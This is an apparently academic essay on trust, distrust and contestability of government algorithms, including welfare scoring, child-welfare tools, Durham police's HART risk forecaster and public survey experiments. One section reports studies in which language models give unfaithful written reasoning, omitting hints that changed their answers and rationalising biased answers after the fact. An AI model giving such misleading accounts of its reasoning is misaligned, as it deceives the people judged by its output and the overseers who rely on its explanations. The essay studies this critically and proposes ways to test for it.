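Paaßen and colleagues borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between a *risk*, which is possible damage that follows from your own decision, and a *danger*, which comes from outside. The agency takes a risk by adopting the program, but Declan faces a danger, because nobody asked him. On Luhmann's view, trust applies only to risk, so it makes no sense to expect claimants to trust the program. This goes too far, because claimants can take risks too. Maeve never chose HMRC's data match, but she chose to time the childminder's standing order to HMRC's payments, which was a risk in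 Luhmann's sense.

Finally, Declan may think that no machine should decide whether a disabled man can pay his rent. If the agency has committed to having a person consider his case, and he expects it to accept the score without doing so, he distrusts it. If it made no such commitment, he has a moral objection to its policy, which may be a good one but isn't a judgement that the agency will break a commitment. The term "healthy distrust" covers both, so it is useful for describing people's unease but vague about how an agency should respond.

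### Distrust among people the state has failed

A conflict of interest gives everyone who depends on an agency the same reason for caution. Some people have further reasons from their own history. In *(White) Tyranny and The Democratic Value of Distrust*, Krishnamurthy (2015) bases her account of distrust on Martin Luther King's writings about the 1963 campaign against racial segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. She defines distrust as confidence that a person, group or institution will not act as justice requires.

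King could distrust people without thinking them malicious. He believed that white moderates had goodwill and agreed that segregation was wrong, but he was confident that they wouldn't act against it unless somebody made them. Birmingham's merchants had promised in negotiations to take down the humiliating racial signs in their stores. A few signs came down briefly and then went back up.

King and his supporters stopped waiting and held sit-ins, boycotted the shops, and marched expecting to be arrested, until 2,500 demonstrators, many of them children, were in jail at once. Newspapers and television showed the police using dogs and high-pressure hoses on young marchers. President Kennedy proposed a civil rights bill that June, and it became law in 1964.

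Krishnamurthy concludes that distrust can protect democracy by moving people to resist tyranny. She compares it to the checks and balances that James Madison wanted in the American constitution. But those checks already existed in 1963 and had failed to protect Black citizens from a white majority, so protest served as a check on the institutions themselves. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that courts and auditors can do all the distrusting on the public's behalf, because they may neglect the same people that everybody else neglects.

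She describes the value of distrust as motivational and contingent, since it depends on what people go on to do. In *On the Democratic Value of Distrust*, Matthes (2015) replies that a confident belief in injustice may just as easily produce apathy. Someone can believe that the welfare office is unjust but keep depending on it and do nothing. Matthes prefers Hawley's account, with resentment added, because deciding not to rely on an institution is already a step towards acting.

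### Refusing a system altogether

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) defines *refusal* as the act of saying "no". People who refuse an automated system ask the public body not to use it at all, whereas most complaints are requests to correct a decision or improve the software. In Amsterdam, for instance, representatives of welfare claimants opposed a fraud model that the city had tried hard to make fair.

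People can refuse an automated system without being hostile to technology. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) rejects one operation, converting a face into measurements that an authority can use. It suggests alternatives, including digital credentials that people hold themselves and show only when they choose.

*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) reports a similar objection from workshops with American parents and child-welfare workers about software that scores families on the risk to their children. Of 32 participants who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes and 5 agreed. Twenty-six said they did not trust child protective services to make unbiased decisions, and one did. The group was small and the researchers do not claim that it represents any community, but its reasons for distrust are informative.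 One mother, for example, had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and took her child away.

She objects to what the agency does with the families it finds, so a more accurate score would not answer her objection. Some participants wanted to use the data to scrutinize the agency instead. One worker said that a family with six past cases is one the agency has failed to help six times. Others wanted the government to give the money directly to families, or to abolish the child welfare system. A few thought the models might reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms were under way.

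Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that public bodies consult people in a way that filters out refusal. Officials record what fits their categories, such as attendance figures and worries about data security, and have no category for "do not build this". Pandey and Saxena call this the *legibility trap*. They studied 22 documents from three places. One of these, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, scores families when somebody reports them to a hotline. The county said community engagement had been a priority. It consulted outsiders such as service providers, advocacy groups and a judge, but no document shows an affected family taking part.

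Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the council's approval. In 2020 Tawana Petty told the council that Detroit, a majority-Black city, was using technology that mostly white cities were banning. A councillor answered that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council voted for the contract. Pandey and Saxena think the council reduced her point about racial injustice to one preference among several. Their reading is plausible, but the council may have listened to her objection and still voted against it, and documents alone can't show which happened.

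Oakland, California, has given some legal force to the refusal of surveillance technology. Its council may approve such technology only after considering the advice of a privacy commission and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. The commission consists of nine volunteers with no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested. Even so, residents can challenge the adoption of a system before it makes any decisions about them, which Declan's right to appeal against his own score would not allow him to do.

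### Trusting and distrusting the same system

People who refuse one use of a system can accept another. Suppose developers trained Declan's program on people with broken bones, and the agency also uses it for depression. He could trust the agency to use the program for his neighbour's broken leg and distrust its use of the program for his cousin's depression. Paaßen and colleagues think this mixture of trust and distrust is typical of somebody who understands what a system can and can't do. It doesn't conflict with the rule that nobody can both trust and distrust the same body over the same matter, because the two uses are different matters.

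Some psychologists treat trust and distrust as two separate scales, each running from low to high, so that a person could score high on both. *Distrust in (X)AI* (2023) asks whether distrust is a distinct attitude or only looks like one because of how researchers measure it. There is little evidence to settle this, since only 6% of papers on how people interact with AI measure distrust, according to a figure cited in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024). People might also score high on both scales because they had different tasks in mind when answering different questions.

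Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, argue that some distrust alongside trust could prevent both overtrust and disuse. Distrust could prevent disuse because a caseworker who knows that the program fails on cases of depression can still use it for cases of broken legs.

### What distrust can cost

Distrust often spreads beyond the task that caused it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how this might happen among welfare claimants. Each bad encounter lowers their expectations of the next, and they advise each other to avoid contact, until their distrust becomes general. They may then miss out on money they are owed. A parent in the child-welfare workshops said that communities "hide in their struggles" instead of asking for help.

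People who distrust a system can still use it. Declan can claim his benefit, keep copies of everything and put off spending the money. Suppose a benefit is worth £1,400 a year, and a claimant thinks she has a one in ten chance of facing a mistaken enquiry that would cost her £600. The expected loss is £60, so she should claim. But if a mother might lose her child by asking for help, it may be rational for her to stay away. Telling her to be more trusting would be poor advice, and the agency would do better to separate its offers of help from its investigations.

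Politicians can also exploit distrust, for example by using every computer error as evidence that the state can do nothing right when they want to abolish a benefit. According to research cited by Paaßen and colleagues, a lasting belief that other people are exploitative is one cause of populist beliefs and conspiracy thinking. Krishnamurthy accepts that distrust may lead to extremism or violence. Defenders of healthy distrust reply that it concerns a specific use of a system, not people or government in general. This distinction is sound, but a family that an agency has wronged twice may find it hard to maintain.

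Distrust can be as ill-founded as blind trust. The psychologist Ruth Mayo, cited by Paaßen and colleagues, calls a distrustful mindset a "double-edged sword" because it makes people better at resisting false information but also more likely to reject true information. Distrust can be especially harmful when powerful people hold it. *Distrust Privilege and the Quest for Invulnerability* (Blog of the APA, 2023) contrasts distrust "from the top", which can keep oppression in place, with distrust "from the bottom", which is a justified response to a history of subjugation.

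Matthes distinguishes good distrust from bad by whether the distrusted party has the commitment they are suspected of not meeting. A white citizen cannot appropriately distrust other white people for failing to favour their own race, because those people have no commitment to do so. The test excludes some prejudice but not all unfounded suspicion. For example, HMRC's suspicion of Maeve was wrong, but it passes the test because claimants have a duty to tell HMRC if they move abroad.

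Whether distrust is justified also depends on the evidence behind it. Paaßen and colleagues point out that anyone who distrusts one thing must be trusting something else, and they would judge the distrust partly by what that is. HMRC trusted incomplete airline records, while Maeve trusted her memory of the bus home from Dublin. Her memory gave her a good basis for doubt, but Declan has no comparable way to know whether a prediction about his spine is wrong.

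An agency may reasonably ask how long it must wait for people to get over their doubts before using a helpful program. Paaßen and colleagues answer that past discrimination and surveillance justify taking time to deliberate. They don't say how much time, and the people the program would have helped go without that help while the agency waits.

### A reserve power or a standing attitude

On one view, legitimacy needs both reasons to trust and an ability to distrust. Sztompka thinks people should seldom use that ability. Matthes holds that cultivating a healthy distrust, particularly of elected representatives, helps a democracy function well, whether or not it prevents an abuse on a given occasion. Both sides agree that people need the ability to distrust, but they disagree about whether having it is enough if hardly anyone habitually looks for reasons to use it.

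People who supervise software seem to need some distrust of it, because somebody who never expects a program to fail has no reason to look for its failures. According to an independent analysis that Pandey and Saxena cite, Allegheny County's program for scoring reports about children would, on its own, have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the reports chosen for investigation. Workers who used their own judgement reduced the disparity to 9%. This doesn't prove that their decisions were better, but they could not have reduced the disparity by deferring to the score.

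Constant vigilance takes a lot of effort from the public. *Skepticism the Virtue of Preemptive Distrust* (2023) observes that under oppression distrust may be both necessary and a burden to the person who has it. Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning in Detroit. It would be unfair to make such effort a duty of citizenship, especially since most of it would fall on people the state already treats badly.

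Sztompka's advice is therefore reasonable for people whose complaints usually get results. If HMRC repays Maeve promptly and corrects its procedure, she can leave most of the checking to auditors. The mother who lost her child after asking for help has no such record to rely on. She has good reason to keep distrusting the agency until it has treated families like hers differently for some time, even if it offers an appeals form she has never used.

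## Whether the principles supply both conditions: a police risk tool examined

When people have good reason to distrust an agency, they need standards to hold it to, and the agency needs to be able to show that it meets standards. Scantamburlo and colleagues propose four benchmarks for public software that they think can serve both purposes: accuracy, fairness, transparency with accountability, and respect for privacy and free expression. Their example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham police in north-east England developed with the University of Cambridge to advise officers about people they had arrested. HART is a useful test because its developers published detailed results, including its mistakes.

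### How the tool worked

After an arrest in England, a custody officer decides whether to release the suspect, hold him, prosecute him or deal with the offence out of court. HART forecast whether the suspect would offend over the next two years, and how seriously. "High risk" meant a serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence. "Moderate" meant only a less serious offence, and "low" meant no offence.

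The forecast only advised the officer, who could overrule it, as Oswald, Grace and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018). A moderate label made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that spared people prosecution if they completed it. A high label ruled the suspect out, according to *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, a report by the campaign group Fair Trials on figures it obtained from the force.

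HART was a *random forest* of 509 decision trees, each a branching series of questions about such things as the suspect's age and number of previous arrests. The answers led to one of the three labels, which counted as that tree's vote, and HART assigned the label with the most votes. A program built the trees from about 104,000 custody decisions made between 2008 and 2012. It gave each tree a different random sample of cases and features, so that the trees would make different mistakes and many of these would cancel out. Most of the 34 features described the suspect's record with Durham police. The others included age, sex, two codes based on home address, and the number of intelligence reports that the police held on the suspect.

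### Accuracy

Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested HART on 14,882 custody decisions from 2013, which its developers had not used to build it. Urwin, who was Durham's head of criminal justice, compared each forecast with the following two years. Her percentages correspond to these numbers of decisions:

| HART's label | Serious offence | Lesser offence only | No offence | Total |
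|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 931 | 1,489 | 332 | 2,752 |
| Moderate | 726 | 4,841 | 2,016 | 7,583 |
| Low | 108 | 865 | 3,574 | 4,547 |
| Total | 1,765 | 7,195 | 5,922 | 14,882 |

HART was right in 931 + 4,841 + 3,574 = 9,346 cases, or 62.8%. Scantamburlo and colleagues compare this with guessing at random in the right proportions, which would be right 41% of the time (0.1186² + 0.4835² + 0.3979²). Forecasting "moderate" for every suspect is a harder baseline to beat, since it would be right 48% of the time. HART beat it by more than 14 percentage points, so its forecasts contained information about the suspects.

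The high-risk label was much less reliable than the overall figure suggests. Of the 2,752 high-risk forecasts, only 931 (34%) were right, although this was nearly three times the rate of serious offences across all cases (12%). HART also labelled as high risk only 53% of the cases that ended in a serious offence. The developers had estimated 73%, based on the data they used to build the tool. Urwin suggests that part of the drop came from a rise in recorded violence and sexual offences in Durham during the test period.

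An "offence" in this table means an arrest. Urwin describes nine cases in detail, six of which count as serious offences. One of the six men was convicted, of murder. A court acquitted another, and the police took no further action against the other four. Six cases, two of them picked by hand, cannot show how often such arrests ended without a conviction, and a man who is never charged may still be guilty. But a suspect could reasonably object to a test that counts him as a serious offender after a court has found him not guilty.

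The records also missed offences. The table lists one man whom HART labelled high risk as having committed no offence. He had accepted a caution for criminal damage, but he had gone to the police station voluntarily, so there was no arrest to record. For this reason, Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* that a tool's accuracy measures only how well it predicts recorded outcomes.

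### How 2% became 98%

In May 2017, the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported that HART's low-risk forecasts were accurate 98% of the time and its high-risk forecasts 88% of the time, but the table gives 78.6% for low-risk forecasts and 33.8% for high-risk forecasts.

The first figure comes from what the developers called a "very dangerous error", where someone labelled low risk goes on to commit a serious offence. This happened in 108 of 4,547 cases, or about 2%. Urwin wrote that the police could therefore be 98% sure of avoiding the worst case. That is fair if it means that 98% of people labelled low risk committed no *serious* offence. But the label was a prediction that they would commit no offence at all, and another 865 committed a lesser one. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out the mistake in a footnote.

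The 88% figure looks like the same mistake in reverse. Of the people labelled high risk, 12% committed no offence, so 88% committed some offence, though usually not the serious one that HART had forecast. This mistake is worse for suspects, because an officer who believed the news report would think someone labelled high risk was almost certain to commit a serious crime, when the chance was about one in three.

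Even the correct figure of 98% needs a comparison. If HART had labelled everybody low risk, 88% of them would have committed no serious offence, so the people it did label low risk were less likely than average to commit one. But a tool that labelled everybody moderate risk would never make a very dangerous error, because it would never call anybody low risk. A low rate of one kind of error is therefore weak evidence of a tool's quality unless we also know the rates of the others.

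The full table gave the public a modest reason to trust HART and let outsiders correct an exaggerated claim about it. It is much less useful to an individual suspect labelled high-risk. He can tell the officer that two in three such labels are wrong, but the table does not show whether his is one of them.

### The choice to prefer false alarms

HART's developers could have reduced the number of wrong high-risk labels, but the tool would then have missed a larger number of serious offenders. They called an overestimate of risk a "cautious error" and an underestimate a "dangerous error". Before the model was built, senior Durham officers decided how much worse a dangerous error was than a cautious one, and the developers adjusted the model to produce roughly two cautious errors for each dangerous one. The 2013 test produced 3,837 cautious errors and 1,699 dangerous ones, a ratio of 2.3 to 1.

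Geoffrey Barnes, the Cambridge criminologist who worked with the police on HART, defends this kind of choice in the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. He sees the real strength of machine learning as letting people decide which errors they most want to avoid. An officer who relies on instinct also trades one error against the other, but without a stated ratio that others can look up.

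Whether the ratio was good depends on what happens to a suspect who is labelled high-risk. Kent and colleagues argue that false alarms are easier to accept when a tool is used to decide who gets extra protection than when it is used to decide who stays in a cell. At Durham, a false alarm denied the suspect help. Of the 2,752 high-risk labels in the test, 1,489 went to people who committed only a lesser offence, the group Checkpoint was meant for. If the police had used HART in 2013, more than half of the people it excluded from the programme would have been eligible under a perfect forecast.

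Because the ratio is published, the public can argue about this policy. Someone could ask why a missed offender counts for twice as much as a false alarm, and whether the senior officers had Checkpoint in mind when they chose the ratio. But no fact about an individual suspect can prove the ratio wrong, so a suspect could not get it changed by correcting his record.

### Fairness when groups differ

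A fair tool should treat groups alike, but this can mean several things. *Calibration* requires that a label mean the same for everyone, so that "high risk" is right equally often for men and women. *Error rate balance* requires that harmless people have the same chance of a false alarm whichever group they belong to, and that offenders have the same chance of being missed. Both requirements seem reasonable, but a tool usually cannot satisfy both.

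Suppose a simpler tool has only two labels, high and low, and the police use it on 1,000 suspects from each of two towns, Eastside and Westside. They later rearrest 400 of the suspects from Eastside and 300 from Westside.

| | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high | 500 | 250 |
| Of these, rearrested | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Labelled low | 500 | 750 |
| Of these, rearrested | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
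| All suspects not rearrested | 600 | 700 |
| Of these, labelled high | 200 (33%) | 100 (14%) |
| All suspects rearrested | 400 | 300 |
| Of these, labelled low | 100 (25%) | 150 (50%) |

The tool is calibrated because, in both towns, a high label is right 60% of the time and a low label is wrong 20% of the time. Yet a harmless person from Eastside is more than twice as likely to get a high label as one from Westside.

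To give Westside the same error rates as Eastside, the tool would have to put a high label on 225 of the 300 people who were rearrested there and about 233 of the 700 who were not. A high label in Westside would then be right only 49% of the time. An officer would need to know which town a suspect came from to interpret the label.

The conflict arises because the towns have different *base rates*, the share of people who are rearrested. If both rates were 40%, or if the tool never made a mistake, it could be calibrated and have equal error rates. In 2016 a dispute of this kind broke out over COMPAS, an American risk tool. Journalists at ProPublica showed that it gave more false alarms for Black defendants than for white ones, and its maker answered that the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

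Kent and colleagues think calibration matters most, because otherwise each officer has to guess how to adjust a suspect's score. That is a strong practical reason, but it assumes that the recorded base rates are accurate. Suppose 400 people reoffended in each town, but the police patrolled Eastside more heavily and caught all 400 there and only 300 in Westside. The towns would be equally dangerous, but the calibrated tool would still give a high label to twice as many people from Eastside as from Westside.

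HART's developers knew that its use of postcodes created this danger. In a 2017 study of HART that Fair Trials quotes, they noted that concentrating police on high-risk postcodes would lead to more arrests there, which would then go into later versions of the model. They defended using postcodes by arguing that no single feature decided a forecast. According to the BBC, they told Parliament that living in a postcode had "no direct impact" and counted only in combination with the other features.

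This defence is weaker than it sounds. The developers could have dropped the feature without losing accuracy if it never changed a label. If it did change some labels, it was most likely to do so when the vote was close. One of Urwin's cases is a 22-year-old man who got 248 votes for high risk, 242 for moderate and 19 for low. His label would have changed if four trees had switched from high to moderate.

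The published results do not show whether HART's errors fell evenly, because they do not give error rates for different groups. Urwin reports that men made up 94% of high-risk forecasts and 77% of low-risk forecasts, but not whether the forecasts were equally accurate for men and women. She also suggests that the racial bias found in America may not apply in Durham, where 97% of people arrested were white. If errors fell evenly, only about ten of the 332 people who were labelled high risk and committed no offence would have been non-white, too few for a reliable comparison. The small number of non-white suspects makes bias harder to measure, but it gives those suspects no reason to think that the tool treated them fairly.

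Error rates for different groups can be a reason to trust a tool or grounds for a complaint about it, but only if the police publish them and say in advance which measure of fairness they mean to satisfy. Otherwise the police can answer a complaint about one measure, such as error rates, by pointing to another, such as calibration.

### Transparency without a reason to answer

Durham was fairly open about how HART worked. The developers published the list of features, the method and the test results, though Kent and colleagues found no public copy of the source code. Oswald and colleagues, who include two of the developers, put the number of decision points in the trees at over 4.2 million. Scantamburlo and colleagues put it at nearly 4.5 million, which would take about 52 days to read at one per second without stopping.

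A suspect's case follows only one route through each tree, but the 509 routes would probably still include thousands of questions. The questions in one tree might be whether he is under 23, then whether he had been arrested for theft before he was 16, then whether the police hold more than nine intelligence reports on him. Another tree would have other questions in a different order. No single tree contains the reason for the label, because the label is only the result of counting the trees' votes. The 22-year-old could learn that he was labelled high risk by 248 votes to 242, but he could hardly dispute that result.

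If a custody officer had told him, "You're high risk because of the two assaults last year", he would have something to answer. He could say that his brother committed one of the assaults, or that he had been defending himself. Either answer might be false, but the officer could check it.

In another of Urwin's cases, the police had arrested a 24-year-old man on suspicion of attempted murder and taken no further action. HART recorded this as one previous murder offence, because its feature for murder offences counted arrests and included attempts. It labelled him high risk by 264 votes to 213, and the police did not arrest him in the next two years. Police records also describe him as violent and suggest that he may have gone on abusing a partner, so the label had some basis. But he had a specific fact to dispute, and he could have found it only if somebody had shown him the 34 entries about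 him.

The police could also have changed that entry to zero and run the forecast again. If the label had dropped to moderate, they would have known that the unproven arrest made the difference, and a reviewer could have decided whether it should count. This test takes seconds and does not require anyone to understand the trees. It gives the suspect a usable reason, although he may need many tests if several facts mattered together.

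Scantamburlo and colleagues mention a different technical remedy, which uses software and cryptography to prove that a public body applied the same approved procedure to everyone. Such a proof would be a good reason to trust that nobody had tampered with HART. It would not help the 24-year-old, because the police would have applied that procedure to him too and counted the same arrest.

Oswald and colleagues drew on Durham's experience to write ALGO-CARE, a checklist for police forces that want to use such tools. Its "Challengeable" section includes questions about how a force will audit the tool and notify individuals "as appropriate", but none about who can change a suspect's label or how quickly. Fair Trials says it is unclear whether suspects in Durham ever learned that a tool had influenced their treatment, or whether they could appeal. The published results therefore did much more to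 help researchers and campaigners distrust HART than to help the people it labelled do so.

### When a machine writes its own reasons

Unlike HART, a language model could give a suspect a written reason for its assessment. Asked to assess his record, it might write that he is high risk because of two recent assaults. This reason is useful to him only if the assaults influenced the answer. Researchers call a model's stated reasoning *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the output.

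*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, for example that a Stanford professor thought the answer was D. When a hint changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering, mentioned the hint's influence 59% of the time. A DeepSeek model without that training did so 7% of the time.

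A custody officer's remark could work like the professor's opinion. Suppose the officer types "I know this family" into the notes, and the remark changes the label from moderate to high. If DeepSeek-R1's results carried over to police work, the written reasons would leave out the remark in about four out of ten such cases. In those cases, the suspect would spend his appeal arguing about the assaults rather than the remark. The experiment used artificial quiz questions and models from early 2025, so the proportion could be very different for a current model reading a custody record.

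*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also justify their answers after the fact when asked ordinary questions with no planted hints. Their explanations can hide a consistent bias towards certain answers, or use plainly illogical steps to reach a result. Models trained to reason did this less often, but still did it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports, from a survey of earlier research, that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model, and that a model can seem faithful while omitting key factors. A police force therefore could not assume that a model which explained its quiz answers honestly would do the same for its answers about arrests.

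*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that a reviewer could use. The reviewer changes the factor given as decisive in the model's explanation and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. If the police deleted the two assaults and the model still labelled the suspect high risk, the assaults were not decisive. They could have run the same test on the 24-year-old's murder count. The test can expose a false reason, but a model may pass even though its explanation left out the officer's remark.

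HART gave no reasons, so it could not mislead anyone about them. A fluent explanation may persuade both the suspect and the officer that they understand a decision when they do not. People also give reasons that were not their real ones, and a police force could treat people and machines alike by withdrawing any label whose stated reason turns out to be false. Even if the stated reason was not the real one, the suspect could then contest it and have the label withdrawn if he won.

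### Privacy and free expression

People who complain about accuracy or fairness usually claim that a tool got something wrong. On privacy grounds, a suspect can object to the use of a fact even if it is true and improves the forecast. He may accept that people on his street are arrested more often than average and still say that the police should not judge him by his street.

One of HART's address codes came from the data company Experian, which sorts households into types for marketing. According to Fair Trials, one type was "Asian Heritage", and another, "Low Income Workers", was described as people with few qualifications who were "heavy TV viewers". A suspect can check how many times the police have arrested him, but he would find it hard to disprove a description of his neighbours. He would also find it hard to challenge the intelligence reports, which HART counted regardless of whether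 they were true. A malicious tip would count as much as a reliable one, and the suspect might not know that it existed.

Limits on data can make a tool less accurate. Apart from the Experian codes, HART relied on Durham's own records. One man in Urwin's study lived outside the area, and other forces held reports of domestic abuse about him. HART had only the record of his current arrest and labelled him low risk by 454 votes out of 509. Police arrested him on suspicion of rape 87 days later, though they took no further action. Urwin thinks the missing records might have raised his label to moderate but not to high. Access to national records would probably have improved some forecasts, but it would also have let the tool use more information about people's lives.

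We can learn little about free expression from HART, because it did not use what people said or posted online. Scantamburlo and colleagues give the example of New Orleans, where police used Palantir software to link people to gang members through criminal records and social media. If people know that a message to a cousin may raise their risk score, they may stop writing to the cousin. A clear rule against using such data would be a reason to trust the police to respect people's private lives, but it would not make police forecasts more reliable.

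### What became of the tool

For about a year from September 2016, HART and the custody officers each made forecasts about the same suspects, and researchers then followed the suspects for two years. Thompson reports in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (2022) that HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. Because HART had three labels, always answering "moderate" would be a fairer comparison than the coin flip Fair Trials uses, but the published figures do not show how accurate that would have been.

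Thompson also reports that HART identified 89.8% of the people who returned to custody for a serious offence. This is hard to reconcile with the 53% in Urwin's test. The 89.8% may be the share of these people whom HART did not label low risk, which was 94% in 2013, but Thompson's wording is unclear.

HART and the officers were similarly accurate overall, but they disagreed widely about individuals. In an early sample of 888 forecasts, HART labelled 134 suspects high risk, and the officers agreed about only 14 of them. A suspect's chance of a high label therefore depended heavily on whether the officer or the tool decided. Oswald and colleagues report that officers tended to choose "moderate" over either extreme, which would have kept more people eligible for Checkpoint.

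Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, according to Thompson, although Fair Trials and Kent and colleagues give the year as 2021. The force said it could not spare the resources to keep refreshing the model and meet its legal and ethical duties. Refreshing matters because the reasons to trust a forecasting tool go out of date as crime and policing change. Durham's decision was responsible, but the force made it for lack of resources, not because a suspect had successfully challenged the tool.

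By then HART had made more than 22,000 assessments of 12,200 people, and 3,292 of those assessments labelled the person high-risk. If two-thirds of those labels were wrong, as in the 2013 test, about 2,200 high-risk labels were mistaken. Some date from the trial, when officers could not see the forecasts. Durham has not published how many suspects it charged or sent to Checkpoint after an assessment, so nobody outside the force can tell how many of the mistakes mattered.

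Other forces are still developing such tools. The public record for *Hampshire and Thames Valley Police DARAT*, a tool for judging risk in domestic abuse cases, describes it as in development and not yet in operational use. Publishing a record at that stage lets people object before the police rely on the tool.

Judging by HART, the claim that the same principles support both trust and distrust holds for two of the four benchmarks. Fairness can support both if the police publish error rates for each group, and transparency can if suspects get the information as well as researchers. Accuracy is mainly a reason to trust, because it is measured across thousands of forecasts and is little help in judging any one of them. Privacy mainly gives people a way to object, and respecting it may make the forecasts worse.

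None of the four gets a mistaken label changed unless somebody has a duty to change it. The police could have taken a few seconds to rerun the 24-year-old's forecast without the murder count. But he would have had to know about the count, and an officer would have had to act on the result.

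## Whether the power to challenge raises public trust: experiments and surveys

Scantamburlo and colleagues predict that the public will probably see a system as illegitimate if people lack either reasons to trust it or the ability to distrust it. The most useful tests of this prediction are *survey experiments*, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of a system and compare their answers. Because the groups are random, a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the descriptions rather than from differences between the people.

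### What people expect from government AI

In 2025 the OECD asked people in its member countries how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 10, that government agencies using AI in future would achieve six outcomes. Answers of 6 or more counted as confident.

| Outcome | Confident | Condition it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Services better suited to individual needs | 43% | Reasons to trust |
| Lower costs | 42% | Reasons to trust, if only in the agency's efficiency |
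| Humans oversee critical decisions and have the final say | 37% | Mainly reasons to trust |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% | Reasons to trust |
| Openness about where and how agencies use AI | 34% | Both |
| Protection of personal information | 32% | Reasons to trust |

The largest group, 35% of people, was not confident of any of the six, while 22% were confident of five or six. In the United Kingdom, over 40% were confident of none.

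The 35% includes anyone who answered 5 or "don't know" to every question, so it doesn't measure distrust. These responses made up as much as a quarter of all answers on a single outcome.

None of the six questions is about whether a person could appeal against a decision or have a mistake corrected, although the OECD itself recommends that governments provide redress. The survey therefore gives good evidence of whether people think they have reasons to trust government AI, but little evidence of whether they think they could challenge it.

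People may not know what powers they already have. In April 2025 the Dutch firm Invior sent a questionnaire to 10,000 members of its citizens' panel. According to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide*, nearly two in five respondents didn't know that European law gives them a right to human intervention when a machine makes an important decision about them. The right can still protect these people if a lawyer or relative tells them about it in time, but it can hardly raise their trust before they know about it.

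### The cost of having no challenge

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested whether people trust the government less when they believe that nobody can effectively contest its AI. They analysed the answers of 1,198 people from an online sample that resembled the British population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person read three descriptions of a public service, one each about tax returns, welfare claims and bail.

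For each service, people read one of five versions, chosen at random. The first described people doing the work, with delays or inconsistent results. The second described AI doing it faster and more consistently. The other three repeated these advantages of AI but each added a drawback: the state had become dependent on the AI, nobody could see how it reached its decisions, or people could hardly contest them.

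After each description, people rated two statements about trusting the government, one about its motives and one about the speed and quality of its decisions. They also rated two statements about losing control over decisions. The average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, were as follows.

| Description | Trust in government | Perceived loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
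| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI does it, with benefits, but is hard to contest | 2.76 | 5.36 |

Reading about the benefits of AI raised respondents' trust by half a point, although they also felt slightly less in control. Adding that the decisions were hard to contest lowered trust by almost a full point, to well below its level when humans did the work. The other two drawbacks lowered trust by about as much. In each of the three groups that read about a drawback, about two-thirds or more wanted the state to use less AI.

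No group read about AI that was *easy* to contest. The experiment therefore measures how much trust a government loses when people learn that they can't challenge its decisions, but not how much it gains by letting them. The gain may be much smaller, because people who read only about the benefits of AI may already have assumed that they could complain to somebody.

The hard-to-contest versions also combined several pieces of bad news. In the tax version, the office had cut its staff, the remaining officials approved most decisions unread, and AI carried out the first review of any objection. Taxpayers could gain the right to a human reviewer only through an expensive lawsuit. The description called the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Any of these details, or the wording itself, could have lowered trust. In a pretest with 301 other people, the hard-to-contest versions did lower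 readers' agreement that they could effectively challenge unfair treatment by the state, by 0.9 points. Readers had therefore understood the intended message, but the other details may also have affected their responses.

The result was weakest for welfare, where trust in the government was only 0.20 points lower with hard-to-contest AI than with human officials, a difference that could be due to chance. This may be because the human version described applicants who urgently needed money waiting four to six weeks, and sometimes months, for a decision. People may think that a fast machine with a poor appeals process is not much worse than that. They still cared about being able to challenge decisions, since trust was 0.87 points lower with hard-to-contest AI than in the welfare version that mentioned only the benefits of AI.

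### The gain from having one

In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) used a *conjoint experiment* to compare systems with and without an appeal. In this kind of experiment, people repeatedly choose between two options that differ in several ways at once. The 2,143 participants, surveyed in the United Kingdom in December 2019, chose between imaginary systems for handling applications. Each judged five pairs of systems for work visas, then five pairs for residents' parking permits, which officials issued either under a strict rule based on location or with wide discretion to consider an applicant's needs.

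The researchers randomly set each system's accuracy, cost and level of human involvement, whether an appeal was possible, and whether information about the algorithm was available. Because they set each feature separately, they could estimate how much each one changed a system's likelihood of being picked. The table gives some of these changes in percentage points.

| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
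|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal, instead of an appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Humans make 75% of the decision, instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| 99% of decisions correct, instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No information about the algorithm | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Cost of £100, instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |

Removing the appeal had a larger effect than removing the humans in all three tasks, and the effects of +1 and +3 for human involvement are too small to be confident of. Where officials had wide discretion over parking permits, people seemed to prefer that humans make only a quarter of the decision. Systems without an appeal also seemed less fair, while human involvement had little effect on how fair they seemed.

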